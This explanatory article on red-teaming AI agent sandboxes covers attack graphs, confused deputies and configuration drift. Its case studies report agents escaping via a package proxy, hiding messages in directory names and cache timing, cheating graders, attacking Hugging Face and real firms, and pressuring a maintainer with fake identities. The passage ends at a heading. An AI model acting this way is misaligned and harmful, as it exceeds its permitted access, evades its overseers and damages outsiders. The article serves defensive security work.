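# Red-teaming infrastructure for unintended paths that AI agents might take

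## What is an unintended path through a system?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line (a shell), a web browser or a programming interface (API). The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. Operators usually run those commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that an agent that can execute arbitrary code could otherwise put critical systems at risk during a test of how dangerous it is. Red-teaming the infrastructure means attacking a sandbox with its owner's permission to find ways out that its engineers did not intend. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity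 evaluation at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A sandbox typically runs the agent's commands in a container, a group of processes with its own view of the files and the network. Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, the machine they run on, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape onto the host. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic gives the same warning about the lighter sandbox that Claude Code offers. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because software imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and code has to break out of that imitation to reach the host. Some operators use both by running the container inside a virtual machine.

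Network rules list the destinations the agent may contact. One of these is often a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages from public sites and keeps copies, so the agent can install them without contacting those sites itself. Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) establish who is calling a service and what the caller may do. Logs record commands and connections so that people or monitoring programs can examine them.

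OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. Each evaluation run had its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The package proxy was Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally. The rules were stricter for some workloads than for others, because some needed to browse the web and others needed no connection at all.

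### Intended and effective access

An unintended path is a sequence of actions that the system permits but that ends in a state its designers meant to prevent. Intended access is what the designers meant to let an agent reach and do. Effective access is what the system, as built and configured, lets the agent reach and do, directly or through other components.

Suppose an agent's designers have barred it from the internet. The network rules block connections from its container to outside addresses but allow connections to a package proxy, which can access the internet to download packages. An engineer who checked these rules one at a time would find nothing wrong. But if the agent can make the proxy fetch an address of the agent's choosing, the agent can reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents did this with Artifactory,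 a package proxy that had internet access only for downloading packages, by making it send other requests on their behalf.

Access generally passes along a chain. If A can make B act, and B can reach C, then A can reach C. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), a post by a company that sells software-development tools, applies this to allowlists, the lists of destinations that a workload may contact. If the workload can take over something on the list, it can also reach whatever that thing can reach. Anyone who draws up an allowlist by asking only what data could leave through each entry will miss these indirect paths.

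Systems also keep connections open for reasons other than packages. After July, OpenAI cut many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (October 2026). It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, each allowing some limited form of internet access. The services used to monitor and identify an agent are therefore also part of the boundary around it.

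Designers rarely write down all the access they intend to allow, so it is hard to tell later whether they ruled out a state or never considered it. A security invariant, which is a statement that must always hold, removes some of that doubt. For example, a tester can disprove "no agent workload can reach the internet" by finding one workload that can.

### Where the paths come from

Unintended paths come from software flaws, misconfigurations, overly broad permissions, and harmless features used for another purpose. Distinguishing these sources helps because they require different fixes.

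A software flaw is an error in a component's code that lets a caller do something the developers meant to forbid. Artifactory had several. One, a server-side request forgery flaw, let the agents choose where the server sent its requests. Another turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's. Some of the flaws were zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the people who could fix them. OpenAI therefore had no patch to install for these, but it could still have limited what a compromised proxy could reach.

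A misconfiguration is a path that opens when the code works as written but somebody has set it up wrongly. In an early case from September 2024, OpenAI was testing its o1 model on a hacking exercise when the target machine failed to start. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* recounts how the model scanned the network, found a container-management service that should not have been open to it, and used that service to start a fresh copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI said at the time that its security did not depend on that boundary. Two years later, a misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that translates site names into network addresses, gave a model in training limited access to the live internet, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (October 2026).

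Sometimes an engineer deliberately chooses a setting that grants more access than the job requires. Many OpenAI workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so agents in supposedly separate runs could write to a place where the others could read. OpenAI's report also describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular update time. The interface couldn't set the time, but the agent found that its browser ran with the rights of root, the unrestricted administrator account, and used them to change the record. The browser's root access was arguably either a misconfiguration or an over-generous permission. As a rough test, a setting is a misconfiguration if the engineer responsible would be surprised by it, and an over-generous permission if they would defend it.

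The hardest source of unintended paths to deal with is a feature that works properly and is set up properly, but is used for a purpose nobody intended. Artifactory lets users create and name directories, and in July agents used those names to write messages to one another. They had earlier left notes in ordinary files, using credentials OpenAI had given them, and the technical report says that this involved no vulnerability. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (October 2026) reports a stranger case from OpenAI's own red-teaming that autumn, in which agents passed signals by manipulating data in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load.

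A vendor can patch a flaw, and an operator can correct a setting or narrow a permission. If the path relies on a feature such as directory names, there is nothing to patch, but the operator can remove the feature, separate the agents that share it, or monitor how they use it.

Real paths tend to combine sources. On 26 June, agents at OpenAI became administrators of Artifactory by using the shared credential (a permission) together with the faulty renewal of access tokens (a flaw). Either one alone would have given them much less. The agents also passed techniques to one another over the improvised message board (a feature). Security testers have long been concerned with such combinations. According to one definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, most such tests look for vulnerabilities that together yield more access than any single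 one.

### Why an agent would take one

An agent can try an unintended path through a system without wanting to escape. On 8 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The agent kept working and eventually tried to get through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, but failed. Four days later, an agent in another run, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on Artifactory asking anyone who had the file to upload it.

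The July evaluation, ExploitGym, involved the same conditions on a larger scale. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. These are correlations within a single incident, but they fit the spreadsheet case well, in which an agent that could not finish by the permitted route kept going and tried whatever else was available.

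An unintended path can go unused until a more persistent model takes it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, while the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posting to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job, so the same sandbox had looked adequate.

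Such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an assistant whose user wanted a class at an Australian gym altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list.

An agent can lack malice without being entirely innocent. One agent in the July incident noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Training had also rewarded some of the earlier probing, which probably made further probing more likely. These facts raise serious questions about the model, but they make little difference to the path, which is equally open to a stubborn agent, a hostile one, or one that has picked up an attacker's instructions from a web page.

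### Testing the system and testing the model

Red-teamers therefore need to test both what the infrastructure would allow anything in the agent's position to do and what a particular model tends to do in that position. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, describes a benchmark for each. SandboxEval probes a testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while untrusted code runs inside it. RedCode tested whether 19 language models would write or execute risky code, using more than 4,000 cases, so even a perfect score would not show whether the sandbox is secure.

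*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures models' skill at escaping a container. The team built 18 tasks around known container weaknesses, gave each model a shell inside the container, and told it to escape. The scores therefore show whether a model can escape through a planted weakness, but not whether it would try without being told to. During development, models also escaped by four routes that the team had not planted. Two relied on default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine, and another on a kernel vulnerability in a set-up meant for a different task. These four routes exposed weaknesses in the test infrastructure itself, and the team responded by disabling password logins, replacing keys and removing unneeded kernel features.

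Confusing the two kinds of test leads to the wrong repair. OpenAI found after the incident that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This improves the model's behaviour but leaves the proxy just as exploitable by the next model, or in the rare run in which the instructions fail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) accordingly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Conversely, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone should not be trusted to contain highly capable models.

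### Four kinds of exercise

Security testers had names for their work long before there were AI agents to contain. The common types of test differ in who runs them, how long they last, where the testers work from and what the purpose is.

| Exercise | Who tests | Duration | Starting point | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Specialists, hired or in-house | A fixed period | Agreed beforehand, anything from the target's name to its full documentation | Exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems |
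| Red team exercise | A group authorised to act as a real adversary would | Often longer, until the group reaches its objective or time runs out | Usually what a real adversary would have | A set objective, such as reaching a particular database |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the published rules | A standing offer | Whatever the published scope leaves open to outsiders | Valid reports of vulnerabilities, for payment |
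| Assumed-breach exercise | Specialists or a red team | A fixed period | A foothold that the client grants, such as a working account or a shell | How far an intruder could get from there |

A red team tests an organisation's defenders as well as its machines. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and the attempt may include deceiving staff by email or telephone. A penetration tester works under tighter constraints and is normally expected to give the client a list of weaknesses, including those that don't lead to any particular goal. AI models can now do the searching in any of these exercises, alone or with people.

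The categories overlap. A penetration tester who starts with an ordinary user account is already close to an assumed breach. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* classes this as grey-box testing and likens it to an attack by an insider or someone with a stolen credential. Testers start inside to measure the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach from a given compromised component. Such an exercise may not need a software flaw. Evolve Security's *Assumed Breach*, which describes a service the firm sells, gives an example that relied entirely on abused credentials and misconfigured accounts.

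Testing for paths an agent might take naturally begins inside the system. As Marchand and colleagues point out, an ordinary intruder has to break in before running a command, whereas an agent's operator gives it that ability on purpose. A test that starts from the company's public website may never get near the package proxy, which is one connection away from where the agent starts.

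## Why do skilled engineers leave such paths open?

In a blog post of 26 August 2026, OpenAI stated that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox from which agents had escaped seven weeks earlier. The company did not describe the tests, but even careful ones could have missed the escape route. A team can confirm that every part of a system meets its specification and still run a system that lets an agent onto the internet. The rule that agents must stay off the internet applies to the whole system, and it may not appear in the specification of any part.

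### Safe parts, unsafe whole

In the earlier example, an agent reached the internet through its package proxy. One engineer could confirm that the firewall passes traffic only to the proxy, a second that the proxy fetches packages for any client with a valid credential, and a third that the login service issues those credentials. All three could truthfully report success, but none would have tested what happens when an agent uses its credential to send the proxy an unusual request through the firewall. The claim that "no agent workload can reach the internet" depends on the result of that test.

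An invariant about what components can reach may hold for each one alone but fail when they are connected, which engineers call composition. This is because every connection lets one component use what another can do. Some other properties do carry over to the whole system. For example, if no component stores credit card numbers, the system doesn't store any either.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet on 9 July, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the internal package proxy, which had its own internet connection and which OpenAI had introduced partly for safety. A tester who had tried only the direct route would have correctly recorded a pass, but missed the route through the proxy.

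Norm Hardy named this pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He described a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records. The compiler was acting on two people's authority at once and had no way to mark which one it was using for a particular write.

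A package proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it uses its own permission to reach the internet on behalf of clients that have no such permission. Hardy's remedy was to have the caller supply the permission along with the name of the resource, so that the deputy cannot do anything for a caller that the caller could not do alone. This works well for a compiler but badly for a package proxy, which exists to fetch things its clients cannot. Its designers must instead restrict which requests it forwards, and if they overlook one kind of request, clients can use it to get around the restriction.

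The deputy may also belong to somebody else. On 26 May, agents in another OpenAI workload had permission to browse the web through a cache that applied central rules. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed in public, used one to set up a small forwarding program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and reached other sites through it. The tokens were valid, and Hugging Face runs programs for anyone with a valid token. An operator who allows agents to write to a site that runs strangers' programs in effect gives them access to much of the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity contributed to the July attack.

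### Drawing the routes

To see such combinations, engineers need a picture of the whole system. Cynthia Phillips and Laura Painton Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, proposed one called an attack graph in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). Each node is a stage of an attack, described by what the attacker controls at that point, and each edge is an action that takes the attacker from one stage to another. Their method builds the graph from a description of the network, a library of known attack steps and a profile of the attacker's abilities. Analysts can then give each edge a level of effort or a probability of success, and use ordinary shortest-path algorithms to find the easiest route to a target or the one most likely to succeed.

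For the sandbox, the starting node would be "the agent has a shell in its container". Edges lead from there to "the agent can send requests to the proxy", then to "the agent can choose where the proxy sends its own requests", and finally to "the agent can reach the internet". If any chain of edges joins the first node to the last, the invariant is false.

Oleg Sheyner, Joshua Haines and colleagues automated the work in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002). They used a model checker, a program that explores every state a described system can enter and reports those that break a given rule. Their rule was a security invariant, such as "the intruder never gains administrator rights on this machine", and the graph showed the routes that broke it. They also looked for small sets of attack steps whose removal would block every route, which helps an engineer who cannot fix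 everything. Even a handful of machines can produce a graph with thousands of nodes, too many to review by eye.

Skilled engineers leave such paths open because the number of possible routes grows quickly with each added step. Suppose an agent's environment has 12 components, including the container, proxy, login service and log server. Counting each direction separately, there are 12 × 11 = 132 one-step routes from one component to another. A two-step route passes through a third component, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 routes, and a three-step route also passes through a fourth, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880. The numbers are smaller if the tester knows where the agent starts, and smaller again if the tester cares about only one destination.

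| Steps in the route | Any start, any end | Starting at the agent's container | From the container to one chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,320 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 11,880 | 990 | 90 |

These figures are upper limits on the number of component sequences, since most pairs of components in a real network cannot connect to each other. But a single connection may carry dozens of kinds of request under several credentials, and each combination is a separate case to test. The growth matters more than the totals. A thirteenth component adds only one review to the 12 needed to check each component individually, but it raises the upper limit on three-step routes from 11,880 to 17,160.

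Attack graphs have a serious weakness. They contain only the steps that somebody has thought of, so a zero-day is an edge missing from the graph. Even if OpenAI's engineers had drawn a perfect graph in April from everything then known about Artifactory, it would not have included the flaws that agents discovered later.

They could have drawn the edge anyway. An engineer can assume that an attacker has compromised the proxy, without knowing how, and ask what the attacker could reach from it. In this case, the attacker could reach the internet. Checking every component this way takes 12 assumptions, and checking every pair takes 66, which is far less work than tracing 11,880 routes. The method also produces false alarms. If an engineer assumes that enough components fail together, the graph connects every component to every other and no longer helps the engineer decide what to fix.

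### Changes that add up

Even a correct graph goes out of date because of configuration drift, in which the running system gradually diverges from the one somebody reviewed. OpenAI blames accidental security gaps on human error, people who change a system without realising that it matters to security, and seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks.

Suppose a monitoring team lets its log server send alerts to an outside paging service in week one. In week three, another team lets agents' containers write to the log server to diagnose crashes. In week five, somebody upgrades the log server, and the new version lets any client choose the address that receives its alerts. An agent can now make the log server contact an outside address. Each change was reasonable, and a different reviewer approved each one. A tester in week four would not have found the path because it did not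 exist yet.

Repairs, like other changes, can leave paths open. OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July after discovering that agents had taken it over. The team removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed, but less than 47 hours after the new instance came online, an agent got through by another route. Agents also rebuilt their message board using requests that needed no login, so removing the shared credential had not stopped them from writing to the proxy.

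Agents alter the system under test. Earlier agents had left key material in a part of the proxy's cache that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to make themselves administrators again. Reviewing the settings alone would not have revealed this path, because it depended on a leftover file.

Drift can happen even when the configuration stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute had long given agents internet access in its cyber tests, and it judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. In its *Incident Report* on what agents did during a July 2026 test, the institute concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In Phillips and Swiler's terms, the attacker's profile had changed, which changed the attack graph even though the network was the same.

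### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident that began at OpenAI developed over more than two months, and staff saw parts of it several times. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on Artifactory, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
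| 26 June | Agents become administrators of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find the takeover and shut the instance down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
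| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs |

Once outside, agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a single compromised worker to administrator-level access in several server clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

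Software flaws in a shared service, several of them zero-days, opened the path. This is the core of OpenAI's explanation for why its tests had not caught the problem, and it is fair for those flaws. But it does not cover the shared credential, which was a permission OpenAI had chosen to grant. Nor does it cover the breakout on 19 July, when agents escaped from an Artifactory container onto the machine beneath by adapting a published exploit for a known Linux kernel flaw. A routine scan for missing patches might well have caught that flaw. The breakout came after the attack on Hugging Face and played no part in it.

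The pressure on the system was also partly foreseeable. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents had already obtained the right answer days earlier by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and OpenAI concludes that the continued attacks did not improve the agents' scores.

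It is harder to establish what OpenAI's staff knew at each point. On 27 June the responders already understood that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network. Eight days later, according to the company, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. So some people in the company had the facts, but they were not the ones who decided to restart the evaluations. The repairs of 5 and 6 July make more sense as a response to a compromised server than to a group of agents that had already found one way onto the internet, had told one another about it, and would soon be running again.

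Another possible reason for the advice of 27 June is that some hacking on the network looks normal while ExploitGym runs. A network scan usually alarms a security team, but agents in ExploitGym are told to hack things. This is a guess, as OpenAI has not explained the advice this way.

A test beforehand could have found the path if it had started where the agents did. Outside bug hunters could not have seen OpenAI's internal network, though they could have looked for flaws in their own copies of Artifactory. An assumed-breach exercise that gave testers an ordinary agent's container and its shared credential would have put them one connection from the proxy, but they would still have needed to discover a zero-day. Even with many runs in which to try, the agents took 18 days to get from their first known attempt, on 8 May, to their first success, on 26 May. A human team on a short contract could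 easily have found nothing.

The proxy itself would have been a better foothold. If OpenAI had given its testers control of Artifactory and asked what they could reach, they would have reached the internet without needing to find a flaw. Run as a red-team exercise against the people on call, the test might also have shown how staff would treat an alert from a hacking evaluation.

### Anthropic and its partner's environment

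Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and in all four the path was a misconfiguration. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player must retrieve hidden data (the flag) from a target machine. One outside partner had built all the evaluations. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

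The incidents occurred in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to access a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

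This is a clear case of misconfiguration by the rough test of whether the responsible engineer would be surprised. The designers had written the invariant into the prompt, but no mechanism kept the network consistent with it.

A short script would have been enough to find this path, without a red team. It would try to open a few outside addresses from within the environment and block the run from starting if any connection succeeded. The difficulty is deciding who should write the script. A penetration test of Anthropic's own network would not ordinarily include a partner's environment, and when one organisation builds an environment for another, each can assume that the other has checked it. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search of old transcripts had missed it.

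On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. When it re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement in the prompt therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour.

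The company also says that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. I see no conflict between the two findings, since the isolation failure explains how the models could reach strangers' systems and the other finding explains why they attacked them.

### UK AISI and the access it granted

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents used an internet connection their operators had deliberately given them. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations.

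According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI had separated the runs from its internal systems, but the agents could still communicate through a public website.

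The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, although it admits that in several cases only a vigilant person prevented harm.

No agent got from its virtual machine into AISI's other systems, and AISI says that none tried. An agent that already has internet access has little reason to break out of its sandbox, so these 122 runs are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

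An overly broad permission opened this path. The engineers knew about the setting and could justify it, because a test without internet access might underestimate what a model can do. That makes this the hardest of the three cases for an infrastructure test to catch. A tester who reported that "agents can reach the internet" would have told AISI about its own decision. For a useful result, AISI would have needed to write down a different invariant, such as "no run may affect anyone outside the institute", and ask a red team to break it. The red team could not lawfully have deceived a real maintainer, but it could have set up its own project and shown that an agent could use its connection to create accounts and submit code there.

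An easier check would have been to confirm that each task had a solution. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. OpenAI's unsolved tasks put agents in a similar position. Anthropic acknowledges that before its incidents it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Impossible tasks lead agents to look for unintended paths, though they do not create those paths. They also do not fully explain why agents go out of bounds, because some of AISI's agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

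### Did anyone give warning?

When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack, on 21 July, it called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Critics replied that people had seen it coming. Fortune pointed out that safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning for years. The Stack, a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

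A warning of that kind is a good reason to assume that agents will probe the sandbox, but an engineer could not have learned from it which component to fix. The signals from inside OpenAI were much more specific. By the end of June, its staff had seen agents on the internet, knew that Artifactory was involved, and knew that agents were exchanging messages there. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

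The people on call deserve some allowance for hindsight, because a timeline written after an incident highlights the alerts that turned out to matter, and they had to judge those alerts without knowing which ones would. This defence is stronger for 27 June than for 7 July. By 7 July, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had seized control of a server on the sandbox boundary, and it restarted cyber evaluations two days after discovering this.

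Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He said somebody should reconsider whether the task ought to continue each time an agent acquires a new capability. Alabi spoke a month before OpenAI published its technical report, which describes network controls rather than any assessment of intent. His advice still fits the record closely, since the agents' effective access grew on 26 May, 26 June and 8 July while the evaluations carried on or soon resumed.

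Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the software vendor LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents had no need for a caching proxy at all. OpenAI says that some workloads needed to install packages and that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as it understood it at the time. Operators can often avoid the problem by installing packages before the run starts, but this requires knowing in advance what an agent will need. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers after the incident, so it evidently decided that the convenience no longer justified keeping the connection.

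## How does a human red team find them?

Well before agents at OpenAI got out through Artifactory, a human red team had used an internal proxy in much the same way. The team belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks, and its client was an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure. Most of the client's Linux servers could not contact the internet directly, but an internal proxy passed the team's traffic to the internet from servers that were supposed to stay offline.

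CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) gives enough detail to follow this exercise from start to finish. The team first had to break into an ordinary corporate network, a step that an agent in a sandbox doesn't need. The rest of the work closely resembles a search for paths out of a sandbox.

### Agreeing on the objective and the rules

The client and the red team first agree on an objective. In this case, it was to get into the client's most sensitive business systems without the defenders noticing. The team pursues a weakness only if it helps them reach that objective. For an agent's sandbox, the objective could be to break a security invariant by sending a message from an ordinary agent's container to an outside address.

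The two sides then write rules of engagement, which list the systems the team may attack, the methods it may use and the people to call if something breaks. A few of the client's employees, called trusted agents, know about the exercise, but the staff who monitor the network usually do not, because it tests them too. In this case the trusted agents told the team which address ranges held sensitive systems, and chose new targets as the team reached the earlier ones.

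Trusted agents also handle deconfliction, which means checking whether suspicious activity comes from the red team or a real intruder. Defenders can usually relax if it comes from the red team, but this is less reassuring when the testers are AI agents. OpenAI's responders knew that the scan of 27 June came from their own evaluation, but they couldn't tell from that what the agents would do next.

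### Getting a foothold

CISA's team started with no knowledge of the client's technology. During reconnaissance, it collected employees' names, worked out the format of their email addresses and looked up the client's security tools. It sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One person ran the team's malicious files, but a technical control the team had not known about stopped the files from working.

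The team then examined the client's internet-facing machines and found a web server running an old, unpatched service. The server already contained a web shell, a small program that lets a remote visitor run commands. The trusted agents believed an outside researcher had probably left it while testing under the client's vulnerability disclosure programme, an open invitation to report flaws. The team reported the flaw and the web shell to the client, and used the web shell as its foothold.

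The client's security staff had already warned management about the flaw, and management had accepted the risk. An outsider then exploited the flaw under the disclosure programme, which won the staff enough support to put a filter in front of the server. But they set the filter to record attacks without blocking them, and the client had still not fixed the flaw when the red team arrived.

### Testing the designers' assumptions

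Once inside the network, testers look for the assumptions its designers made. Every barrier depends on an assumption about who can reach it and what they can do. Testers try to state each assumption in a sentence and then look for a case where it is false.

CISA ran two other exercises. In 2022, a team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States (CISA, 2023). In 2023, a team attacked a federal agency without notice (CISA, 2024). The assumptions in the table are reconstructed from what the teams found.

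| Assumption | What the team found | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A server barred from the internet cannot contact outsiders | An internal proxy forwarded its traffic | Infrastructure operator (2024 advisory) |
| Traffic from the security staff's cloud addresses comes from the security staff | The trusted range belonged to a public cloud provider, and the team could obtain an address in it | Infrastructure organisation, 2022 |
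| Ordinary users have ordinary rights | Several ordinary accounts had administrator rights on important servers | Infrastructure organisation, 2022 |
| The vulnerability scanner only inspects machines | The scanner's password gave full control of every machine in one part of the network | Federal agency, 2023 |
| The parent organisation monitors DNS traffic, so the defenders need not | The defenders did not watch for intruders using DNS to communicate | Federal agency, 2023 |

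A vulnerability scanner needs broad access, so anyone who steals its password gets that access too. The logging and authentication services that OpenAI kept connected after July posed a similar problem. Testers therefore pay particular attention to anything that many machines trust, such as login servers, backup systems and management software. In the 2022 exercise, the team took control of employees' workstations through the software that managed them. CISA recommends extra restrictions and monitoring for such software because it can control thousands of machines.

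### Chaining small weaknesses

At the infrastructure operator, the account behind the web shell had more rights than it needed, and the team used them to become an administrator of the web server. That server was connected to a shared file store that held the personal directories of hundreds of users. The client had changed one of the store's default settings to accommodate a few old systems, which let an administrator of any connected machine read everyone's files. The team found 61 private keys in those files, which work like passwords for logging in to servers. Two of the accounts the keys unlocked had full control of hundreds of machines.

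Within a week of entering, the team had access to multiple servers. After about two weeks, it had taken over a domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to a Windows network.

A reviewer who saw only one of these weaknesses, such as an account with a few too many rights or an exception needed for an old system, might reasonably have given it a low priority. SpecterOps (2026) warns that a configuration that seems minor can become dangerous when it connects to several others. The company sells tools and services for finding such chains, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but CISA's exercise supports it. The client could have broken the chain by restoring the file store's default setting. The team then could not have read everyone's files from the web server and would have had to find another route.

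Chains can cross from one organisation to another. The federal agency's network had trust relationships with several partners' networks, meaning each accepted some of the other's logins. At one partner, the team cracked the password of an account that lacked the rights to take over any machine there. But the account let the team query a second partner's network, where it cracked the password of a more powerful account and got onto a machine. CISA observes that regular assessments rarely cover such routes, because different organisations own the networks, legal agreements hinder testing, or vendors disclose too little.

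Testers learn from a dead end only if they know what stopped them. At the federal agency, they took over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system but could not cross into the Windows network because they had no Windows credentials. They entered the Windows network separately, through a phishing email, and later showed that with Windows credentials they could cross from the Solaris servers undetected. Nothing but the lack of credentials had blocked them, so a team that gave up after the first attempt might have wrongly reported that the two networks were properly isolated.

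### Proving access without causing damage

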